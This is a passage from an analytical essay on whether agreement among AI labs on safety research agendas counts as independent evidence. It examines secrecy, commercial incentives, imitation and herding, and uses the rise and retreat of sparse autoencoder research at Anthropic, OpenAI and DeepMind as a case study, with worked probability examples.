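Tang and Yang's other measurements are better evidence that the agents' ideas were narrow. They converted each idea and paper into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the distances between the lists. The average distance between two ideas in the same research area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers. The agents' ideas were also closer to their starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, while the human papers that followed were 0.410 away.

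Using different models added little variety. The average distance between ideas from different language models was 0.570, still below the human figure. GPT-5.4 was the only commercial model from a frontier lab in the study, and its ideas were the most alike. Their average distance was 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the corresponding human papers.

Applying Tang and Yang's findings to safety agendas is an inference, because they didn't study AI labs. If the findings do apply, Anthropic and OpenAI might each ask their own agents for ideas about supervising advanced AI, give them the field's best-known papers to read, and get similar suggestions because the agents stay close to those papers. If both labs then adopted one of these projects, an outsider would see two companies with different models and staff reach the same conclusion.

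People at the labs would still decide which suggestions to pursue, and could reject those that looked too familiar. The other four models in the study were also fairly small, and a lab's best internal system might make more varied suggestions. The risk is greatest where researchers use agents to decide what to study. If they use agents only to run experiments, each lab can gather more evidence of its own.

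### What secrecy does to agreement

A lab that stops publishing some of its work gives other labs less to copy. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could still contribute to the wider field.

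This kind of embargo could make labs less alike, because for six months a rival interested in the same question has to run its own experiments. Agreement between them would then be stronger evidence. But researchers who change jobs still take what they know with them, and a lab that can't read a rival's latest paper may rely more on older papers that everyone has read.

Secrecy can also make each lab less accurate. Ajeya Cotra, one of FAR.AI's interviewees, criticised researchers such as those at MIRI for keeping their results private. She argued that secret work gets little feedback from people with other perspectives, and that groups with impressive results would be more tempted to share them. If nobody corrects the labs' mistakes, an outsider loses some of the benefit of their isolation.

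Limits on publication also make agreement look stronger than it is. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind's new approach made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products. Much safety research does expose such weaknesses. Publication review at another company might delay or stop a study like Anthropic's hint test, which reflected poorly on Claude.

Suppose three labs independently test a method and publish only if the test succeeds. As in the running example, a test succeeds with probability 0.6 if the agenda is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Two labs publish successes, and the third publishes nothing. A reader who assumes the third lab never ran the test gets a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 = 4, which raises the probability that the agenda is good from 30% to 63%. But if the third lab did run the test, the test must have failed, so the ratio is only about 2.3 and the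 probability rises only to 49%.

The reader usually won't know which is true. If there is an even chance that the third lab ran the test, the ratio is about 3.3 and the probability is 59%. Under this publication rule, the published results would be unanimous for every method, including bad ones that most labs had tried and abandoned.

An embargo does less harm here than a rejection in internal review. Outsiders can correct their estimate when an embargoed paper appears after six months, but may never learn that a rejected paper existed.

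## Common commercial incentives and imitation of rivals

Two labs that share no staff, training or reading can still choose the same agenda because it helps both of them sell AI models. Outsiders usually can't see how much commercial incentives influenced a particular decision, but they can ask whether a company would have wanted the research even if it did nothing to reduce large-scale risks.

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues asked this about each main kind of safety research. They first looked for papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published from January 2022 to July 2024 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They searched the labs' websites and a large preprint server, found 80 papers, and put each in the category that fitted it best.

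Of the 80 papers, 39% were on human feedback and 24% were on mechanistic interpretability. Ten were on robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unfamiliar or hostile, and nine were on safety evaluations. These four categories accounted for 69 of the papers. Two of the eleven categories, AI control and multi-agent safety, had none.

Delaney and colleagues then considered three commercial reasons for doing each kind of research. The research might improve the company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. The table summarises their analysis.

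| Approach | Papers | Commercial reasons to pursue it | Commercial drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend | More speculative methods pay off late |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help improve models | Customers barely notice it, and it could hasten regulation |
| Robustness | 10 | Lets companies sell AI for high-stakes uses | Can lower peak performance |
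| Safety evaluations | 9 | Help satisfy regulators and support claims of safety | A failed test can harm the company's reputation |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Reduces liability for serious accidents | Could make AI agents less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | Makes products more dependable | Some of the work is very theoretical |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's training methods) | 2 | Few at present | Unlikely to improve current products |
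| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law | Adds little usefulness |
| Model organisms | 1 | Few | Could bring alarming publicity, liability and new rules |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Helps AI agents cooperate | Blame for failures is unclear, which weakens the incentive |
| AI control | 0 | Could let a company use a model it doesn't trust | Implies that the company's models may be hostile |

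The labs published most where their commercial reasons were strongest. This is suggestive, but Delaney and colleagues didn't score the incentives, and they wrote the analysis knowing how many papers each category had. They also left out the values of founders and staff, because it was unclear which categories these would favour.

Interpretability may be an exception to the commercial pattern. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 17 or 19 papers in that category (Delaney and colleagues give both totals), and they suggest that this might reflect the company's own history and values more than incentives that all AI companies share. An outsider who took the papers from this period as a sign that three labs favoured interpretability would have been relying mostly on Anthropic's work.

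Labs may still have been working on a subject even if its category contains no papers. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of cooperation. The search missed it partly because its title lacked the right keywords. Labs also have good reason to keep some robustness research private, since attackers could learn from it.

### What has changed since 2024

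Delaney and colleagues made predictions that partly test their analysis of incentives. They expected labs to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, and thought model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would stay unattractive to labs.

They correctly expected labs to take up control if outside researchers showed it was promising. By 2026 all three labs were offering mentoring on it through MATS, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists a DeepMind loss-of-control team whose work includes control and tests of alignment. They also expected AI to do more of the research, as it has in Anthropic's automated experiments.

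The prediction about model organisms seems to have held up less well. Delaney and colleagues expected the fear of bad publicity and liability to deter companies, though they allowed that Anthropic might continue anyway because its researchers pioneered the approach. By 2026, all three labs were mentoring newcomers on this subject too. The other two labs' interest is some evidence in the agenda's favour, because a purely commercial account predicted the opposite. The evidence is modest, since mentoring a few fellows costs a lab much less than staffing a team.

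Newer counts mostly measure how much safety research the labs publish, and give less detail on how it is divided between subjects. The *Shallow review*, for instance, lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for DeepMind and 13 for OpenAI, and describes them as only "some" of each lab's work.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 a year to 1,282, and their share of accepted papers from 0.5% to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 35% were on interpretability, 19% on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18% on alignment training. Only three were on model organisms and two on control.

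These figures can't show whether the labs changed course after 2024, because most of the papers' authors work outside them and the count excludes preprints and company reports. The categories also differ from those of the 2024 study. Some labels are uncertain too. A second language model agreed in 85% of cases on whether safety was central enough for a paper to count, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance.

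Still, Silva and Oduro's count is a useful check on the commercial explanation. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet conference papers are also concentrated in a few subjects, and interpretability is the largest. These subjects may be popular partly because they are easy to measure. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people. A doctoral student who needs a publishable result and a company that needs a quick one might both prefer a project with a clear score. Academics may also choose subjects that improve their chances of being hired by a lab.

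Commercial incentives can also lead labs to neglect the same subject. Strauss and colleagues found 8 company papers on misinformation and 53 from universities, after dividing credit among the authors' institutions. Six company papers dealt with persuasion, flattery and similar effects on users, and none studied addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them. The searches covered only titles and abstracts, so they probably missed some work. But companies have little reason to publish evidence that could reduce sales or help someone sue them, so an outsider shouldn't treat their silence as three separate judgements that a harm is minor.

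Strauss and colleagues also attribute the labs' priorities to a philosophy that puts possible future catastrophes above present harms. If so, labs could share a blind spot even without a financial reason for it.

### Why three adoptions can be weaker evidence than one

A shared incentive affects the likelihood ratio differently from a shared source. Suppose an agenda has a 0.5 probability of helping products, in which case every lab adopts it whether or not it is good for safety. Otherwise the labs judge it separately, and each adopts a good agenda with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.3. The observer doesn't know which case applies.

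One lab then adopts a good agenda with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.65, or about 1.23. For two labs the ratio is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6²) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.68 / 0.545 ≈ 1.25,

and for three it is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6³) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.608 / 0.5135 ≈ 1.18.

Adoption by three labs is weaker evidence that the agenda is good than adoption by one. Labs that judge for themselves often disagree, even about good agendas, whereas labs that all follow commercial incentives never do. Each further adoption therefore makes it more likely that the agenda helps products, in which case the adoptions are no evidence about safety. For someone who is initially 30% confident that the agenda is good, the probability of the commercial explanation is 72% after one adoption, 85% after two and 92% after three. If ten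 labs all adopted it, the likelihood ratio would be almost exactly 1.

If two labs adopt the agenda and the third declines it, the commercial explanation is impossible in this model, because all three labs would have adopted an agenda that helped products. The labs must therefore have judged the agenda separately, and their verdicts have a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.3. This split raises the 30% belief to 49%, compared with only 34% when all three labs adopt the agenda.

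The table shows how quickly even a small chance of a shared incentive reduces the value of agreement.

| Chance that the agenda helps products | Ratio of one adoption | Ratio of two | Ratio of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 2.34 | 2.37 |
| 0.25 | 1.47 | 1.64 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.18 |

Agreement is therefore much stronger evidence when an outsider can rule out a product benefit. If three labs separately judge an agenda with no commercial value and all adopt it, the ratio is the full 8. A 10% chance of a hidden benefit reduces it to about 2.4. Few agendas are certain to have none, because research that doesn't improve a product can still help a company hire or reassure a regulator.

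The calculation also assumes that good and bad agendas are equally likely to help products. If safer systems tend to be more useful, an agenda's commercial appeal is some evidence that it is good. For example, if good agendas help products with probability 0.6 and bad ones with probability 0.4, the ratio is about 1.65 for three adoptions and 1.45 for one. Unanimity is then once again stronger evidence than a single adoption, though still much weaker than three independent judgements.

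### A safety method that also sells

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest example of a safety method with a product benefit. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described this method of training on people's preferences in 2017. Delaney and colleagues' three commercial reasons all favour it, because a model trained this way is less likely to produce text that insults customers or breaks the law, and it responds to what a user is asking for instead of just continuing the text.

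Almost any company selling a chatbot would have adopted RLHF, whatever it believed about the risks from advanced AI. Assuming a 0.9 chance of adoption for commercial reasons, adoption by three labs is only about 1.02 times as likely if RLHF has long-term value for safety as if it doesn't, so it is almost no evidence of that value.

Commercial value and safety can even conflict. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained to please its raters may learn to flatter. A company may lose little from this flattery, at least until its users notice. Strauss and colleagues list flattery and lower answer quality among the side effects that alignment research has overlooked.

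The broad human feedback category also covers research with much weaker commercial appeal, such as debate, in which two copies of an AI argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on ready-to-use methods such as RLHF because debate could take years to become useful. A lab that gives debate a permanent team reveals more about its views on safety than one that improves its RLHF, although both fall in the same category in the 2024 count.

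### Benchmarks that rise with capability

Labs can also appear to agree about progress because they all report better scores on the same safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how far such scores simply follow general ability.

The researchers first collected the results of many language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one capability score for each model using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests that accounts for the most variation between models. They then measured how closely scores on each safety benchmark tracked this capability score across models.

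Many of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked general capability. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A lab could improve its result by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. But on a benchmark of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to look less safe. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present gains in general capability as progress on safety, and they want researchers to report how closely a new safety benchmark tracks capability.

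If three labs report that their models have become safer on a benchmark of this kind, growth in computing power may explain all three results. Their agreement would be no evidence that any of their safety agendas worked, even though the labs ran separate tests on separate models.

A safety benchmark can measure something important even if its scores correlate closely with general capability. A medical system that makes fewer factual errors harms fewer patients, even if it improved only because the model got bigger. The correlation may also arise because the companies that can afford the most capable models can also afford the most safety training, so their models might score well on both kinds of test for different reasons. Comparing versions of the same model with and without a particular safety method would separate the effects of capability and safety training better than comparing models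 from different companies.

Later studies define safety research differently. Silva and Oduro, citing Ren and colleagues, put general reliability and explanation in a separate class so that generic improvements don't count as safety. Roytburg and Miller count robustness and explainability as safety in their study of safety and ethics research. Silva and Oduro compare the two classifications and conclude that the scope of safety is a matter of definition. Delaney and colleagues also saw no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes models more capable. For judging agreement between labs, the boundary matters less than whether a result would have improved anyway.

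### How later labs can copy earlier ones

A shared incentive can affect all the labs at once, but imitation happens in sequence, because a lab can copy only what it has already seen. Two 1992 papers, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* by Abhijit Banerjee and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how sensible people could all copy a mistake.

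In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be the better one. Each person also has some private information, which favours B for 99 of them and A for one. If that one person chooses first and goes to A, the second person can tell that the first one's information favoured A. This cancels out the second person's own information, so they go with the general opinion and choose A. Their choice reveals nothing about what they knew, so the third person is in the same position, and everyone ends up at A.

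In an information cascade, later actors copy earlier ones and ignore their own evidence. Suppose a research agenda is equally likely to be good or bad. Each lab has private evidence that is right two times in three, and it can see what earlier labs chose but not why. A lab tosses a coin if its own evidence and the earlier choices balance out.

The first lab follows its own evidence, so its adoption has a likelihood ratio of 2. The second lab also adopts the agenda if its own evidence is favourable. If its evidence is unfavourable, the two labs' evidence cancels out and it tosses a coin. It therefore joins the first lab with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 if the agenda is good, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 if it is bad. Its adoption has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, so the two adoptions together have a ratio of 2.5.

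The third lab will now adopt the agenda regardless of its own evidence, because unfavourable evidence would only halve the ratio from 2.5 to 1.25, which still favours the agenda. Its adoption therefore gives an outsider no new evidence. The same is true of every later lab, since each reasons from the same two choices. An outsider who began 30% confident in the agenda should rise to 52% and stay there, however many labs join, whereas three independent adoptions would justify 77%.

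Cascades can easily go wrong. If an agenda is bad, the first two labs both adopt it 22% of the time, and they both reject a good one equally often. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two labs start afresh. A hundred labs that can see one another's choices end up backing 29% of bad agendas, only slightly fewer than the 33% that a single lab would adopt judging alone.

These cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes a failed experiment that is as informative as one lab's private evidence, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.25. The next lab with unfavourable evidence would then decline, so labs would be using their own judgement again. This would happen even if fifty labs had already adopted the agenda, because their support rested on the choices of the first two. A sudden retreat by several labs after one bad result would be consistent with a cascade, but the result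 might also have been very convincing.

Real labs can avoid this trap. They publish papers that explain their reasons, so a rival can see the evidence as well as the choice. They can also try an agenda with two researchers before assigning it twenty. The model fits best when a lab announces a new programme without saying what persuaded it.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and then DeepMind followed with their own versions. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* notes that critics might call some of OpenAI's safety work, such as its Preparedness Framework, derivative of Anthropic's. The dates are consistent with copying but don't prove it, because a policy takes months to write and OpenAI may have begun before it saw Anthropic's.

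### Copying to protect a reputation

Managers may also follow rivals they think are wrong. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) studies managers who care whether others think they are good at their jobs. It cites John Maynard Keynes's remark that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

The argument assumes that good judges tend to reach the same view because they notice the same real evidence, while poor judges are guessing. Someone who agrees with a colleague therefore looks more like a good judge, even when both turn out to be wrong.

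A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of all research managers are good judges, who are right 80% of the time and always agree with each other. The rest guess. If observers assume that managers act on their honest views, they will rate a manager as follows once the result is known.

| Result of the manager's choice | Probability that the manager is a good judge |
|---|---|
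| Right, along with a rival | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong, along with a rival | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

A manager who doubts an agenda that a rival has just adopted has an even chance of being right. Going along would earn the manager an average rating of 56%, compared with 33% for dissenting, so a manager who cares mainly about reputation will go along. Keynes's claim that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally is slightly too strong on these numbers, because a manager who succeeds alone is still rated a little higher than one who fails along with others. Once observers realise that managers go along to protect their reputations, they learn nothing about either the second manager or the agenda from that manager's choice.

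This pressure may be strong in research on advanced AI, because nobody will know for years which agendas were right. If observers never learn the result, agreeing with a rival gives a rating of 60%, compared with 33% for disagreeing. A research leader who ignored an agenda that both rivals were pursuing might have to explain the omission to recruits, journalists and graders long before anyone could tell whether it mattered.

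Publishing more evidence would weaken an information cascade, but it might not stop this kind of herding, because the manager already has doubts and hides them. It would help more if employers rewarded people for recording their reasons and predictions at the time, so that a well-argued dissent didn't look like incompetence.

Scharfstein and Stein's model leaves out the rewards for being different, which encourage labs to start new agendas. Scientists get the most credit for being first, and a lab with a distinctive programme can attract people who want to work on it, as Anthropic has with interpretability. Herding is more likely once an agenda is well known, because a lab may then be blamed for staying out, even though it would get little credit for joining.

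### A pledge matched in public

In one recent case, OpenAI openly followed a rival. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

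OpenAI described its pledge on embedded evaluators as a response to Anthropic's, so an outsider would be wrong to count the two pledges as independent endorsements. If Altman would have matched any popular safety commitment by a close rival, his pledge adds nothing to Amodei's as evidence that the idea is good.

OpenAI may have favoured outside evaluators before Anthropic's announcement. A company that lets evaluators examine its unreleased models might have to delay a product while a competitor goes ahead, so both companies could believe evaluators were worth having and still wait for the other to move first. In that case, Anthropic's announcement removed OpenAI's reason to wait, and OpenAI's pledge reflects a view it already held. Internal proposals from before September would help to distinguish this from copying, but outsiders rarely see them.

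Other companies have since accepted some outside checks, though not necessarily embedded evaluators. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. NDTV Profit (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatures are weak evidence that the six companies each reached their own judgement, since the president promoted the accord and a company that refused would have stood out. Meta signed two weeks after Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, so its signature doesn't show that it accepted the rest of Amodei's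 argument.

Companies can also follow each other in backing away from a commitment. Axios reports that Meta and the three labs have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds, and that reviewers called these changes "moving the goalposts". If OpenAI admits evaluators mainly because Anthropic does, it may also stop admitting them if Anthropic does.

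A pledge made to match a rival's may still be sound. If evaluators find a dangerous flaw in an OpenAI model, the finding is equally valid whether OpenAI invited them out of conviction or to keep up with a rival. If different teams use different tests on the two companies' models, copying the policy would produce more independent evidence than the labs had before.

An evaluation's result depends partly on who chooses the evaluators. Delaney and colleagues warned in 2024 that outside testers who rely on AI companies for work may design tests that are too easy, as some financial auditors have been too lenient with the firms that pay them. If two labs hire the same lenient evaluator, their clean reports could contain the same error.

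## The rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders at three labs

Between October 2023 and August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for finding readable concepts inside a language model. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team announced it was giving this research a lower priority. The papers record much of what each team borrowed and what it checked, so an outsider can work out how far the three labs' agreement counts as independent confirmation.

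### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to interpret these numbers, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. In 2022 Anthropic researchers proposed the superposition hypothesis to explain this. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern spread across many neurons. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

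An SAE is a separate, simple network that tries to undo the overlap. It converts the activations x into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. In the version Anthropic published in 2023,

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

The SAE learns the weights W and offsets b during training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in f is the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own direction, stored as a column of W₂. The rebuilt activations x̂ are the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus the offset. Training minimises

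‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is λ times the sum of all the feature strengths, so every feature the SAE uses adds to the loss.

If this works, each feature responds to one recognisable thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature that responds to apostrophes. Removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". SAEs appealed to safety researchers because nobody has to specify the concepts in advance, so an SAE might reveal one that researchers hadn't thought to test for. Some hoped that SAEs would eventually produce a complete inventory of a model's concepts.

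### What each team borrowed

Cunningham and colleagues worked outside the large labs, at organisations including EleutherAI and Apollo Research. They had a language model describe each feature from sample texts, then use the description to predict where else the feature would be active. The SAE's features scored higher on this test than neurons or features found by several older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one.

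A few weeks later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, its own study of a small model. Two groups had found readable features in different models at almost the same time. This is the closest the early history of SAEs comes to independent confirmation, although both groups started from the superposition hypothesis.

| Date | Team | What it took from others | What it tested itself |
|---|---|---|---|
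| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Anthropic's superposition hypothesis and OpenAI's method of scoring descriptions | Whether features in two small models are easier to describe than neurons |
| October 2023 | Anthropic | Older research on sparse coding | Whether an SAE finds readable features in a small model |
| April 2024 | DeepMind | Anthropic's basic design and measures of quality | A "gated" design, on models with up to 7 billion parameters |
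| May 2024 | Anthropic | Mainly its own earlier work | SAEs with up to 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic's design as a baseline, and a 2013 technique called TopK | An SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and new measures of quality |
| July and August 2024 | DeepMind | A 2019 technique called JumpReLU | A further design, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models |

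The labs made technical contributions of their own. For example, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) at DeepMind fixed a flaw in Anthropic's design, in which the penalty makes an SAE understate how strong a feature is. If the true strength is 1 and the penalty's weight λ is 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + f, where f is the SAE's estimate of the strength, and this is smallest when f is one half. Their solution, in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, was to separate the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of its strength. Their SAEs needed about half as many active features to rebuild the activations equally well. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty and kept only the k strongest features for each piece of text.

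The teams also shared people. Hoagy Cunningham, lead author of the 2023 paper from outside the labs, and Callum McDougall, who later co-wrote DeepMind's March 2025 report, are both authors of Anthropic's May 2024 paper. The OpenAI team was part of Superalignment, which Leike left for Anthropic just before OpenAI's paper came out. Gao and colleagues thank Trenton Bricken, lead author of Anthropic's 2023 paper, for comments on a draft, and Chris Olah of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of DeepMind for discussions. Author lists and acknowledgements can't show who persuaded whom, but they do show that the three labs were in contact when they reached the same view.

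### What three adoptions showed in mid-2024

The three labs' work was good evidence that SAEs could be trained on large models, because each lab used its own models and computers, and a team that failed would have noticed. The labs also took the method seriously. DeepMind reported that Gemma Scope used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

It was much weaker evidence that the features were the concepts a model really uses, or that they would help with safety. The teams judged SAEs largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations using few features. One of Anthropic's measures, which DeepMind adopted, is how well the model still predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. An SAE scores 100% if the predictions are no worse than before, and 0% if they are as bad as when all the activations are set to zero.

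Gao and colleagues pointed out that this measure is lenient, because setting the activations to zero damages the model so much that even a poor SAE looks good by comparison. Their largest SAE scored 98.2%, but with it in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Anthropic and DeepMind relied on the same measure, so both could have overrated their SAEs. OpenAI added evidence of its own by checking the measure it had borrowed.

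OpenAI also tested whether single features matched 61 known categories, such as the language or sentiment of a text. The features matched these categories better than single entries in the activations did, but this was an easy comparison, since a classifier can use all the entries at once. Gao and colleagues noted that many of the GPT-4 features still responded to a mixture of things, and called for more work on which measures predict practical usefulness.

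### DeepMind's practical test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a more practical test at DeepMind. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, the tools should already make some useful task easier. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, including when the user tries to disguise it with a jailbreak, a wording designed to get past a model's safeguards.

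They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. They trained both methods on about 4,000 labelled prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some of the harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as those that only asked the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

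The linear probe did better than the SAE classifiers on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features could, and they also did well on new prompts of a familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

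Another comparison suggested that the SAEs were discarding relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals, its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

SAEs did help find faults in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the main comparison. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the results slightly understate the SAEs' contribution. Smith and colleagues add that simpler methods might have found the same fault.

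The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research and speculated that the interpretability field was "somewhat over invested" in SAEs. It said it might return to them if someone made progress on their main flaws. The probing result alone wasn't enough to justify the change. Smith and colleagues also cited disappointing results from other projects on probing, on steering a model's behaviour and on removing knowledge from a model.

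Those other results need discounting too. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who helped write DeepMind's report, also co-wrote the main probing study it cites, by Kantamneni and colleagues. The steering study, by Wu and colleagues, shares no authors with the report, so it is better independent support.

### Whether the test was a fair one

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson from its probing result. He argued that a classifier restricted to a few concepts might do no better on unfamiliar prompts even if the SAE had broken the model's activations down perfectly into readable concepts. In his view, the experiment tested whether relying on a few concepts helps a classifier, not whether the SAE had found the right ones. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for instance by excluding obviously irrelevant ones.

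One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team had changed its priorities because of many results, and that its members disagreed about how much weight this one deserved. He would have been content if SAEs had performed nearly as well as the probes, but he thought such a large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues had already conceded part of Marks's point. They were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform the probes on this task, because "harmful intent" may be a vague mixture of many ideas with no single feature of its own.

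Marks's objection is convincing about whether the features are real, but less so about whether SAEs are useful, because labs need to detect harmful prompts and a cheaper tool did that better. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts probably had "a big update to make".

DeepMind's test was still more informative than another lab's adoption would have been. The team had stated what it expected, the result could have gone either way, and the team had invested too much in SAEs to want a bad result. In the running example, if labs follow a shared source 70% of the time, three adoptions raise the probability that an agenda is good from 30% to 54%, and a fourth would raise it to only 57%. If a good method would fail a test like DeepMind's 30% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, one failure after the three adoptions would bring the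 probability back down to 31%.

If Marks is right that a good method could easily fail this test, the 30% figure is too low. If it were 60%, the failure would leave the probability at 47%. The failure would still change the estimate by more than a fourth adoption would.

### The 2026 sanity checks

An SAE's features are hard to check because nobody knows the true concepts inside a real model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. About 20 were active at a time, and as in real models, some were far more common than others. The researchers gave each SAE the correct number of features in advance.

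Three of the four designs tested, including DeepMind's JumpReLU, recovered only 7% to 9% of the artificial features, usually the most common ones. OpenAI's TopK recovered 43%, and 99.9% in a simpler test where all the features were equally common. All four designs still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in real models, so these percentages may not apply to a language model.

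Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real models, Gemma and Llama. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed part of the network at random values or kept its directions close to a random starting point. These versions should have had little chance to learn the models' concepts, yet they did almost as well on standard tests.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Near-random version |
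|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions of features predict their activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a known category from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The table makes ordinary and near-random SAEs look slightly more alike than they are, because for the last two tests it shows whichever near-random version did best. Across all versions and models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on those two tests. TopK's advantage on artificial data disappeared on a real model.

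The results for the near-random versions weaken the case for SAEs as it stood in mid-2024, because the labs had relied partly on tests of this kind. Even three entirely separate teams could all have passed such tests without finding the concepts their models use. The results don't prove that ordinary SAEs find nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs.

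### How the labs use the method in 2026

DeepMind has kept SAEs for exploratory work, such as tracing puzzling behaviour or faults in a dataset. This fits its team's later turn towards "pragmatic" interpretability.

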